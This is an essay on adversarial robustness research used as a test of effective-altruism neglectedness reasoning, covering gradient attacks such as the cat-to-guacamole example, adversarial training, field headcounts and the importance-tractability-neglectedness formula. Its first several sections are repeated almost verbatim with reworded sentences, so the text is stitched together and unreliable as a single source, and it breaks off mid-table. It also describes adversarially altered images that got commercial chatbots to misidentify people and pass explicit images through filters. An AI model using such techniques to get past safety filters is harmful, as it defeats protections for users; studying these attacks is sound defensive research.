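# Adversarial robustness research as a test of neglectedness reasoning

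## What adversarial examples are and why safety researchers had to rank them

An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately builds or alters to make a machine learning model fail. The best-known examples are photographs altered to cause errors in a classifier, a model that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. The attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then mislabels the photograph, often with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs on inputs that an attacker chooses. Researchers have written thousands of papers on it since 2013, but they still cannot build an image classifier that reliably withstands a competent attacker.

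Robustness also matters to a debate about how people who worry about advanced AI should divide their time. A common rule of thumb, neglectedness, holds that one more researcher does more good where few already work. Robustness has thousands of papers, so by that rule it looks like a poor choice. It is a useful test of the rule because the research goes back far enough for us to check what it achieved.

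### The cat and the guacamole

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has spent much of his career breaking proposed defences, gave alignment researchers a short history of his field. He first showed them a photograph of a tabby cat, which a state-of-the-art model labelled correctly with 88% confidence. He then showed an altered copy that looked the same to the audience, but the model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini granted that nobody has a reason to make a model mistake a cat for guacamole. He was worried that the same weakness appears in every machine learning model, including ones whose mistakes would matter.

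Finding such a picture takes the same mathematics as training the model. Training starts from a loss, a number that is large when the model's answers are wrong. In gradient descent, a program calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to move each of the model's parameters to reduce the loss, then takes a small step that way and repeats. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which way to change each colour value to make the wrong label more probable.

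Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, gives working code for a cat and the label guacamole. The target is Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Starting from the cat picture x, each round of the attack does two things:

1. x ← x + α · ∇ log P(guacamole | x), a step of size α in the direction that makes "guacamole" more probable;
2. clip every colour value so that it stays within ε of where it began.

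Athalye set ε at 2/255, or two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The losses the program printed convert to probabilities for guacamole of about 1.5% after 10 rounds, about 56% after 20, and more than 99% after 100. Rotating the picture by 22.5 degrees undid the effect, so Athalye ran a second attack that averaged the gradient over random rotations and allowed changes of 8/255. The network still classified the new picture as guacamole when he rotated it.

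Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and gave adversarial examples their name. In their best-known figure, the network labels a row of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes that a reader can barely see. Two other findings explain why the result unsettled people. Random noise did far less damage than a directed search. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read left 51% correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. The altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models, but the transfer meant that an attacker might not need access to the model under attack.

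The idea of adversarial examples is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of an email could get it past a spam filter. Spammers were meanwhile misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that researchers who later studied deep networks rediscovered things that security researchers already knew.

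### What a claim of robustness has to specify

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker may do, and most of the field's vocabulary exists to pin that down.

A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to know, what they may change and what resources they can use. For Athalye's cat, the attacker knows every parameter of the network, may move each colour value by up to two notches, and takes 100 gradient steps. An attacker trying to get malicious software past a detector has different limits, since they may change the program as much as they like provided it still does its damage. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist that every defence come with a threat model, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness without one.

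The cat image also came from a norm-bounded attack, which can change an input only by a small, mathematically limited amount. A norm measures the size of a change. The norm Athalye used is the largest change to any single colour value, while other norms add the changes up in various ways. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers obey no such limit. They defend norm-bounded attacks as a minimum standard because a model that fails under these artificial rules will almost certainly fail under looser ones, and because the rules are exact enough to let researchers compare results.

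Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues measured it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% against an attack with one gradient step, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. A more thorough search finds more failures, so any published robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

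Mądry and colleagues got their network by adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs constructed to make it fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already tried this with a fast one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general problem as one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

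The inner part is the attack, which searches the permitted set S for the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible for a picture x with the correct label y. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss on those altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the attack took seven steps each time a picture came up in training. The method also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, on which the same architecture reached 95.2% when trained on them alone.

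An adaptive attack, finally, is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence being tested. Carlini demonstrated one in his talk, using a defence that had appeared that year at a leading computer security conference and had 92% accuracy on unaltered pictures. When he ran the attack supplied with the defence, accuracy rose to 100% on his sample, although an attack should lower it. Carlini guessed that if following the gradient one way made the model more accurate, following it the other way should make it less so. He changed one character of the code and accuracy fell to 5%. A standard attack would have made this defence look robust. Defenders' own attempts at adaptive attacks don't help much either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports successful attacks on thirteen published defences, most of which the defenders had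 tried to test adaptively.

### A small community with a long list

Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want, especially future systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them. Some study how to train models on human judgements, while others study how to supervise work too complicated for a person to check, or how to interpret what happens inside a network. "AI safety" is a looser term that also covers related technical problems and policy work.

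These researchers use "catastrophic risk" to mean something much larger than a faulty product. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with high social impact, describes existential risks in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* as catastrophic for future generations as well as for people now alive. FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, set a similarly high bar in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It would count robustness as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if people could always cheat those systems out of an extra 10% in a trade. By that standard, labelling a cat as guacamole is harmless in itself and matters only if the same weakness could contribute to something irreversible.

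Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it quickly. If a strong adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is good evidence that the failure won't happen by chance either. Adversarial testing is therefore useful to anyone who expects to hand important decisions to a machine, whether or not they expect attackers. FAR AI added a more specific worry, that many alignment proposals rely on one model to train or check another, and the checking model would itself be open to attack.

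But robustness was one item on a long list. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the technical work into robustness, monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment, and what it called external safety, which includes using machine learning against cyberattacks. Each heading covered several research programmes. The paper encouraged work on robustness but warned researchers not to rely too heavily on small norm-bounded changes to inputs.

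Very few people were available to do this work. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the number at around 400. Stephen McAleese, in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated the number of technical AI safety researchers alone at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025.

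These counts are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader remembered at most 30 people in 2015, when the model's estimate was about 50, while another found the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly low. I would not rely on the difference between 300 and 400, but even if every figure were doubled, the field would be small enough that a few dozen people changing subject would alter what it worked on.

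## What adversarial examples are and why safety researchers had to rank them

An adversarial example is an input that someone builds or alters to make a machine learning model fail. The best-known examples are photographs altered to fool a classifier, a model that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. The attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then mislabels the photograph, often with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs on inputs that an attacker chooses. Researchers have written thousands of papers on it since 2013, but they still cannot build an image classifier that reliably withstands a competent attacker.

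Robustness also matters to a debate about how people who worry about advanced AI should divide their time. A common rule of thumb in that debate is neglectedness, the idea that one more researcher does more good where few already work. A subject with thousands of papers looks like a poor choice by that rule. Robustness is a useful test of the rule because the research goes back far enough for us to see what all that work achieved.

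### The cat and the guacamole

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has published many papers breaking other people's defences, gave alignment researchers a short history of his field in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). He began with a photograph of a tabby cat, which a state-of-the-art model labelled correctly with 88% confidence. He then showed an altered copy that looked essentially the same to a human, and the same model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini granted that nobody is going to carry out this particular attack, but he worried that all machine learning models share the weakness, including ones whose mistakes would matter.

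Finding such a picture uses the same mathematics as training the model. Training reduces the loss, a number that is large when the model's answers are wrong. In gradient descent, a program calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to move each of the model's parameters to lower it, then takes a small step that way and repeats. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which way to change each colour value slightly to make the wrong label more probable.

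Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, gives working code for a cat and the label guacamole. The target is Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Starting from the cat picture x, each round of the attack does two things:

1. x ← x + α · ∇ log P(guacamole | x), a step of size α in the direction that makes "guacamole" more probable;
2. clip every colour value so that it stays within ε of where it began.

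Athalye set ε at 2/255, or two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Based on the loss the program printed, the network assigned guacamole a probability of about 1.5% after 10 rounds, about 56% after 20, and more than 99% after 100. Rotating the picture by 22.5 degrees undid the effect. Athalye then ran a second attack that averaged the gradient over random rotations and allowed changes of up to 8/255, and the network still classified that picture as guacamole when he rotated it.

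Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and named them. In one figure, a network labels a set of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes that a reader can barely see. Two other findings made the result especially unsettling. First, random noise did far less damage than changes chosen to fool the network. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Second, the altered images could also fool other networks, even ones trained on different data. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models, but the finding meant that an attacker might not need access to the model under attack.

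The idea is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a spam filter. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that the later literature on deep networks rediscovered things security researchers already knew.

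### What a claim of robustness has to specify

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker may do, and much of the field's vocabulary exists to pin that down.

A threat model is the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they may change and how much computation they can use. For Athalye's cat, the attacker knows every parameter of the network, may change each colour value by up to two levels, and takes 100 gradient steps. An attacker trying to get malicious software past a detector may change the program as much as they like, provided it still does its damage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often impossible to refute.

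The cat was also made with a norm-bounded attack, which can change an input only by a small, fixed amount. A norm measures the size of a change. Athalye's norm is the largest change to any single colour value, while other norms combine the changes differently. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers obey no such limit. They defend these tests as a minimum standard because a model that fails under the artificial rules will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, and because the rules are exact enough to let researchers compare results.

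Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues measured it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a 0–255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but only 56.1% under an attack that took a single gradient step, 50.0% under one that took seven, and 45.8% under one that took twenty. A more thorough search finds more failures, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

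Mądry and colleagues got their network by adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs constructed to make it fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already tried this with a fast one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general problem as one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

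The inner part is the attack, which looks for the change δ, within the permitted set S, that makes the loss L as large as possible for a picture x with the correct label y. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss on those altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the attack took seven steps each time a picture came up in training. The method also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, where the same architecture reached 95.2% when trained only on unaltered pictures.

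An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defence it tests. Carlini demonstrated one in his talk. He took a defence that had appeared that year at a leading computer security conference, with 92% accuracy on unaltered pictures, and ran the attack its authors supplied. Accuracy rose to 100% on the sample he used, although an attack should lower it. Carlini guessed that if following the gradient one way made the model more accurate, following it the other way should make it less so. He changed one character of the code and accuracy fell to 5%. Defenders who try adaptive attacks on their own work can still miss the one that succeeds. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports successful attacks on thirteen published defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

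### A small community with a long list

Alignment researchers work on getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, and many are thinking of future systems more capable than the people supervising them. Some study how to train models on human judgements, and others study how to supervise work too complicated for a person to check, or how to interpret what happens inside a neural network. "AI safety" is a looser term that also covers related technical problems and policy work.

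These researchers use "catastrophic risk" to mean something much larger than a faulty product. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, describes existential risks in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* as catastrophic for future generations as well as for people now alive. FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, set a similar threshold in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It would count robustness as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if people could cheat those systems out of an extra 10% in a trade indefinitely. By that standard, labelling a cat as guacamole is harmless in itself, but the underlying weakness matters if it could contribute to something irreversible.

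Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it, and if a powerful adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that the failure won't happen by chance either. This is useful to anyone who expects to hand important decisions to a machine, whether or not they expect attackers. FAR AI had the more specific worry that many alignment proposals rely on one model to train or check another, and the model doing the checking would itself be open to attack.

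But robustness was one of many safety problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the technical work into robustness, monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment, and what it called external safety, which includes using machine learning against cyberattacks. Each heading covered several research programmes. The paper encouraged work on robustness but warned researchers not to focus too heavily on any one simplification, such as small norm-bounded changes.

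Very few people were available to do this work. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. Hilton (2023) put the number at around 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 300 technical AI safety researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025.

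These counts are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess. One reader remembered at most 30 people in 2015, when the model's estimate was about 50; another found the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly low. Even if the true numbers were double, the field was small enough that a few dozen people changing subject would have altered what it worked on. Anyone who took up robustness in 2017 was passing up another problem that might have had only a handful of people working on it, or nobody.

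### The puzzle

Many safety researchers therefore left robustness to the many academics already working on it. FAR AI wrote in 2023 that the safety community had also often assumed robustness would come naturally as models grew more capable and general. FAR AI doubted this, but still rated robustness low on neglectedness and low to medium on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort could be expected to bring. It was more excited about alignment methods that would still work when the models involved were vulnerable.

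Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call even the norm-bounded "toy" version of the problem largely unsolved after a decade of work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an accompanying testing tool, describes steady gains on the standard benchmarks, but also a series of defences whose claims failed under stronger attacks.

These failures now occur in products that people use. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using only public models and basic techniques known for over a decade. They then gave the images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, without knowing how those systems work inside. Across hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify a person or let explicit images past a filter, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time.

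Some researchers see progress, arguing that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack, but argue that the field has barely improved against the worst case, which is what a safety researcher would have wanted help with.

Adversarial robustness looked relevant to safety, but many safety researchers stayed away, partly because so many people were already working on it. The problem was still unsolved more than a decade after Szegedy and colleagues' paper. It may be very hard, in which case a few dozen more people would probably have changed little and staying away did no harm. Or most of the thousands of papers may have addressed something adjacent to what safety needed, or been too weak to build on. In that case the subject was more neglected than it looked, and its popularity was a poor reason to avoid it. Counting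 papers is not enough to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

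## How neglectedness reasoning ranks research areas

The usual argument against joining a crowded field is that the people already in it have done the most useful work. Holden Karnofsky made this argument part of a method for choosing what to fund, which compares causes by how important, tractable and uncrowded they are. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, he developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of the funder Open Philanthropy. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money.) 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the three criteria into a formula.

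### Three factors that multiply

A person choosing a career wants to know how much good one more worker would do on each problem, and a donor wants to know the same about one more dollar. Both are hard to estimate directly, so the formula splits the answer into three parts:

- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage growth in resources
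- neglectedness = percentage growth in resources ÷ one more person or dollar

When you multiply the three factors, the share solved and the growth in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel. The product is the good done per extra person or dollar.

Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Solvability, which most other writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources going into it. Neglectedness depends only on the resources already going into the problem. One extra person adds 10% to a field of ten people but 0.1% to a field of a thousand.

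Suppose that solving some problem would cut the risk of human extinction by 10%, that 1,000 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve a tenth of it. Together the 1,000 newcomers would cut the risk by 1%, so each would cut it by 0.001%. If 10,000 people already worked on the problem and doubling their number still solved a tenth of it, the same progress would take 10,000 newcomers, and each would do a tenth as much good.

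80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much good, so readers can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with 10,000 gets 4. This gives the smaller field a hundredfold advantage, which the larger one can offset only through greater scale or tractability.

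It is often unclear whose work to count, because people can contribute to solving a problem without meaning to. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where few researchers try to prevent the underlying causes directly, but biomedical research as a whole is vast and has probably produced most of the progress. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort by people consciously working on the problem. It accounts for everyone else by lowering the tractability score, since those others will already have tried many promising approaches. An assessor could instead count everyone and weight each person's work by how closely it bears on the problem. Both methods should give roughly the same answer, but mixing them penalises a field twice for the same work. This happens if someone counts every academic paper towards how crowded the field is, then also lowers tractability because academics have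 already tried everything.

Neglectedness estimates also need to count money and people separately. *A formalization of negelectness* points out that a field with plenty of money and few researchers is short of researchers rather than "somewhat neglected". 80,000 Hours scores such a field by its more abundant resource, so the score could discourage the people the field needs.

### Why each doubling should count equally

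Treating doublings as the natural unit assumes that going from 1,000 workers to 2,000 achieves about as much as going from 100 to 200. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave a reason to expect this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His argument concerned problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten, such as designing an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is a different kind of problem, because a planner can roughly estimate the cost.

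In his model, a problem has a difficulty D. Spending D resources solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, but suppose we can name a smallest plausible value x and a largest plausible value y. Since we don't know even the order of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, which makes D as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. Its density at a difficulty u between x and y is

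1 / (u · ln(y/x))

and integrating that from x to z gives the chance that z resources are enough:

P(success by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of z adds ln 2 to the top of this fraction, so it always raises the chance of success by the same amount, ln 2 / ln(y/x). If a problem might take anything from 10 to 10,000 person-years, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. Going from 10 to 20 person-years therefore adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which takes a hundred times as much extra work.

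Now suppose that people have spent z resources and failed. That rules out every difficulty below z. Before anyone started, the chance of still being unsuccessful at this point was ln(y/z) / ln(y/x), and the chance that the next unit would be the one to succeed was the slope of the success curve, 1 / (z · ln(y/x)). Dividing the slope by the chance of having failed so far gives

P(next unit succeeds, given failure so far) = 1 / (z · ln(y/z))

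For the problem that might take up to 10,000 person-years, the numbers are:

| Person-years spent without success | Chance that one more solves it | Chance that doubling the total solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.22% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.043% | 30% |

The middle column gives the argument for working on neglected problems. After 1,000 person-years of unsuccessful work, one more person-year is worth about 1/33 as much as it was after 10.

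The last column shows a weakness in the model. Doublings are equally valuable only when judged from the start. After each failure, the next doubling looks more likely to succeed, because the model guarantees success by y and y is getting closer. Once z passes about 37% of y, the estimated chance of success from a single extra unit also rises as people keep failing. Most people who had failed for that long would conclude that they had set y too low. Cotton-Barratt also considers the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, the chance of success from one more unit is α/z, where α depends on how hard such problems tend to be. The result is similar because the main term in both versions is 1/z.

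In a second post, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt turned the chance of success into a value. B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and p is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y, which allows for problems that may have no solution:

value of one more unit = B · (1/z) · p / ln(y/z)

This expression contains all three factors. B is the scale. One more unit of resources increases the total by a fraction 1/z, which is the neglectedness. The last term is tractability, the chance of success per proportional increase in resources. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework and took the match as some evidence that the framework was robust. But the match depends on the log-uniform assumption, which is where the 1/z comes from.

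In this formula, tractability varies much less than neglectedness. If y is ten times z, ln(y/z) is 2.3, and if y is a million times z, it is 13.8. A problem's score falls only by a factor of six if it might need 100,000 times more work, but by nearly the full factor of 100,000 if it has already received 100,000 times more work. An exception is a perpetual motion machine, for which p is close to zero and nothing else in the formula can make up for that. The model also fits badly when we know early success is impossible, as with sending people to other stars.

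Cotton-Barratt argues that returns to a whole research field should also be roughly logarithmic if the difficulties of its problems span several orders of magnitude, the benefits of solving them have little to do with their difficulty, and no single discovery is worth much more than the next best. Even if researchers know nothing about which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, they solve the easy ones first. In one simulation, he gave a field 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and divided the effort equally among those still unsolved. The rate of return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of the rate after 200, close to the fifth that exactly logarithmic returns would give. But the simulated researchers worked on every problem. If real researchers leave a whole class of problems alone, the easy ones in that class remain unsolved, however many people work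 on the rest of the field.

### Diminishing returns and replaceability

People often give a second reason for avoiding a crowded research area, that somebody else will do the work anyway. This argument, called replaceability, differs from diminishing returns because it depends on what other people will do next rather than on what earlier researchers have left to do.

In January 2020 almost nobody had worked on a vaccine against the new coronavirus, so returns had hardly begun to diminish. But governments and companies were about to spend billions on one, so others would have done much of an early volunteer's work anyway. The reverse is true of a subject that a government funds for thirty years and then abandons. Earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, but nobody else would probably make the ones that a newcomer makes.

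Cotton-Barratt treats the two separately. The formula with 1/z describes a problem with a single funder. When others are working on the problem and would eventually solve it anyway, an extra unit of work mostly brings the solution forward. If they would solve it in year n, while putting in R(n) units a year, one extra unit now brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years. With 500 people at work in that year, an extra person-year brings it forward by about seventeen and a half hours. It also saves the others a person-year of work at the end, which they can use for something else.

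If other people's spending grows at a steady rate, the formula for the value of reaching a solution sooner is nearly the same as before, but with this year's spending, R(0), in place of the total so far, z. Cotton-Barratt applied this formula to fusion, using rough guesses of $5 billion in annual spending, $1,000 billion in annual benefits, and a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times its current level. The estimated benefit to society from an extra dollar was $22. Fusion was already well funded, but the scale of the benefit more than made up for that.

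A field's current headcount is a rough guide to both quantities, which may be why people conflate the two claims, but it can mislead about either. Two fields of the same size today can differ tenfold in how much work has already been done in them. If a field's spending has grown by 5% a year, its total spending so far is 21 times its current annual spending, but only twice that amount if spending has doubled every year.

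Cotton-Barratt also assumes that nobody else changes their plans because of the newcomer. He expected this to be approximately right but noted that it could fail in either direction. Good early work may attract other people, or others may contribute less because the newcomer has taken the best opportunities. Even if others would have solved the problem anyway, they might have taken much longer. If they would have found the solution five years later, the newcomer has gained five years, which matters a great deal if the harm would have come in the third year.

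### Objections to ranking by neglectedness

One objection to the three-factor formula from critics within effective altruism is that the cancelling proves nothing, because any quantity cancels if you put it in both the numerator and the denominator. If you knew all three factors, you would already know how much good an extra person does and would not need to split it up. Defenders reply that the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. That is true of neglectedness, since people can count staff and budgets, and sometimes true of scale. It is much less true of tractability, which 80,000 Hours says is typically the hardest of the three to score and usually settles by judgement for problems that need new techniques. An assessor who has no idea how tractable anything is will be tempted to give every problem a similar score, and headcount then strongly affects the ranking.

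People also disagree about how returns change as more work goes into a problem. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020), an animal welfare researcher, describes looking into issues such as fish bred for bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. He at first counted it as an advantage that apparently nobody worked on them, but then noticed how hard it would be to start, with no existing knowledge to build on, nobody to train new staff, and few donors who had heard of the problem. In an interview that saulius quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill describes returns as an S-curve, which rises slowly while people work out where they can contribute and flattens only later. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at very small scales but thinks they normally diminish. The difficulty of starting makes a problem that nobody has worked on less attractive as an alternative to a crowded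 field, but it is not itself a reason to join a field that is long past its slow start.

Some problems also yield no benefit until someone solves them. A vaccine that is 90% complete protects nobody, and all the work that goes into it is equally necessary, so one could object that there is no reason to value the later work less. The log-uniform model is a good answer to this objection. Every problem in the model is all-or-nothing, but expected returns still diminish because nobody knows how much work a solution will take. The answer no longer applies once we know how much work remains. Someone who can see that a proof lacks one step has good reason to supply it, however many people have already worked on the proof.

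Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguishes three meanings of "neglected". It can mean that more resources would go to promising work, that you care about the cause much more than society does, or that few people and dollars go into it. Only the first matters in itself, but the other two are easier to measure, so Oesterheld expects that most people use those. Even if returns do diminish, they may do so quickly or slowly, so to estimate the value of one more person from a headcount, you need to know the scale and shape of the returns curve, which differ between causes.

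The choice of curve can greatly change the estimated value of an extra dollar. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. It also reports that in 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled returns at GiveWell with a flatter curve, on which the value of an extra dollar falls as 1/r^0.375, where r is the amount already spent. If one field has 100 times the resources of another, an extra dollar there is worth 1% as much with logarithmic returns and 18% as much on the flatter curve. It is hard to measure which curve is right for a young research field. MacAskill and two co-authors have since proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor that describes how existing work affects the value of more work. *ITN framework* explains that leverage also covers problems with constant or increasing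 returns.

A crowded problem could still rank first if it were far more tractable than its rivals, but there is a simple argument that this is rare. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. One doubling would then be enough to solve a problem ten times as tractable, and few important problems are that close to a solution. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Most problems that people know how to attack at all would have a better chance than that with 1,000 times the resources. So most problems should fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. 80,000 Hours allows a wider range in its scores, a factor of 10,000 for tractability, but this is still much narrower than its ranges of a million for neglectedness and 100 million for scale.

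That argument assumes logarithmic returns and sets aside problems that have no solution or that nobody knows how to approach. It is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about a problem. But after a decade of published attempts, people know quite a lot, and the results of those attempts should count for more than a rule about typical problems.

The objection most relevant to a crowded field is that people don't choose what to work on at random. Suppose problem A matters ten times as much as problem B, returns to both are logarithmic, and everyone knows this and wants the same things. People will move to whichever problem lets them do more good until A has ten times as many workers as B, at which point the two are equally good choices. A problem with no workers is probably a bad one, since otherwise somebody would have taken it up. Real people are less well informed and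 want different things, but as long as they know something the newcomer doesn't, their presence is some evidence that a problem is worth working on.

80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when other people neglect a problem for bad reasons, but argues that they often do. It thinks society is far from efficient at doing good and greatly undervalues some groups, above all future generations. Someone who cares about such a group more than most people do should expect to find good opportunities that others have passed over.

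The penalty for crowdedness should be smaller than a simple count of the people in a field implies, for reasons that depend on why they entered it. If they share the newcomer's goals, their number suggests that the easy work is done, but also that the subject is important, which partly offsets the penalty. If they entered for other reasons, their number is poor evidence of importance, but they may have left undone much of what the newcomer cares about.

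### Four premises to test

Adversarial robustness has had far more researchers than most safety problems. Four things have to be true for this to imply that one more researcher would do correspondingly less good there.

1. **Past work counts equally.** The total z treats one person-year like any other. If much of the work was mistaken or repeated what others had done, the effective effort, meaning past work counted only so far as it advanced the problem of interest, is smaller than the total. This helps a newcomer only if they can avoid whatever made the earlier work ineffective.

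2. **The work was aimed at the problem that matters.** Biomedical research has helped with ageing because the two subjects share questions and methods. Academic work on robustness reduces what is left for safety researchers only if it has a similar connection to the failures they worry about. A well-staffed problem can also have approaches that hardly anyone is trying, as *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) argues.

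3. **Researchers took the best opportunities first.** They may instead have taken the ones that were easiest to publish, fund or measure. Those overlap with the most useful ones to some extent, but where they don't, good opportunities can survive thousands of papers.

4. **Others will deliver the solution.** This premise is about the future, so it could fail even if the other three hold. The academics would have to keep working on the problem, finish before the solution is needed, and produce something that the builders of advanced AI systems can and will use.

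## How much work goes into adversarial robustness

Published counts of the relevant research differ by a factor of nearly 200, mainly because they cover different things.

| Kind of paper | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research of every kind, broadly defined | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 |
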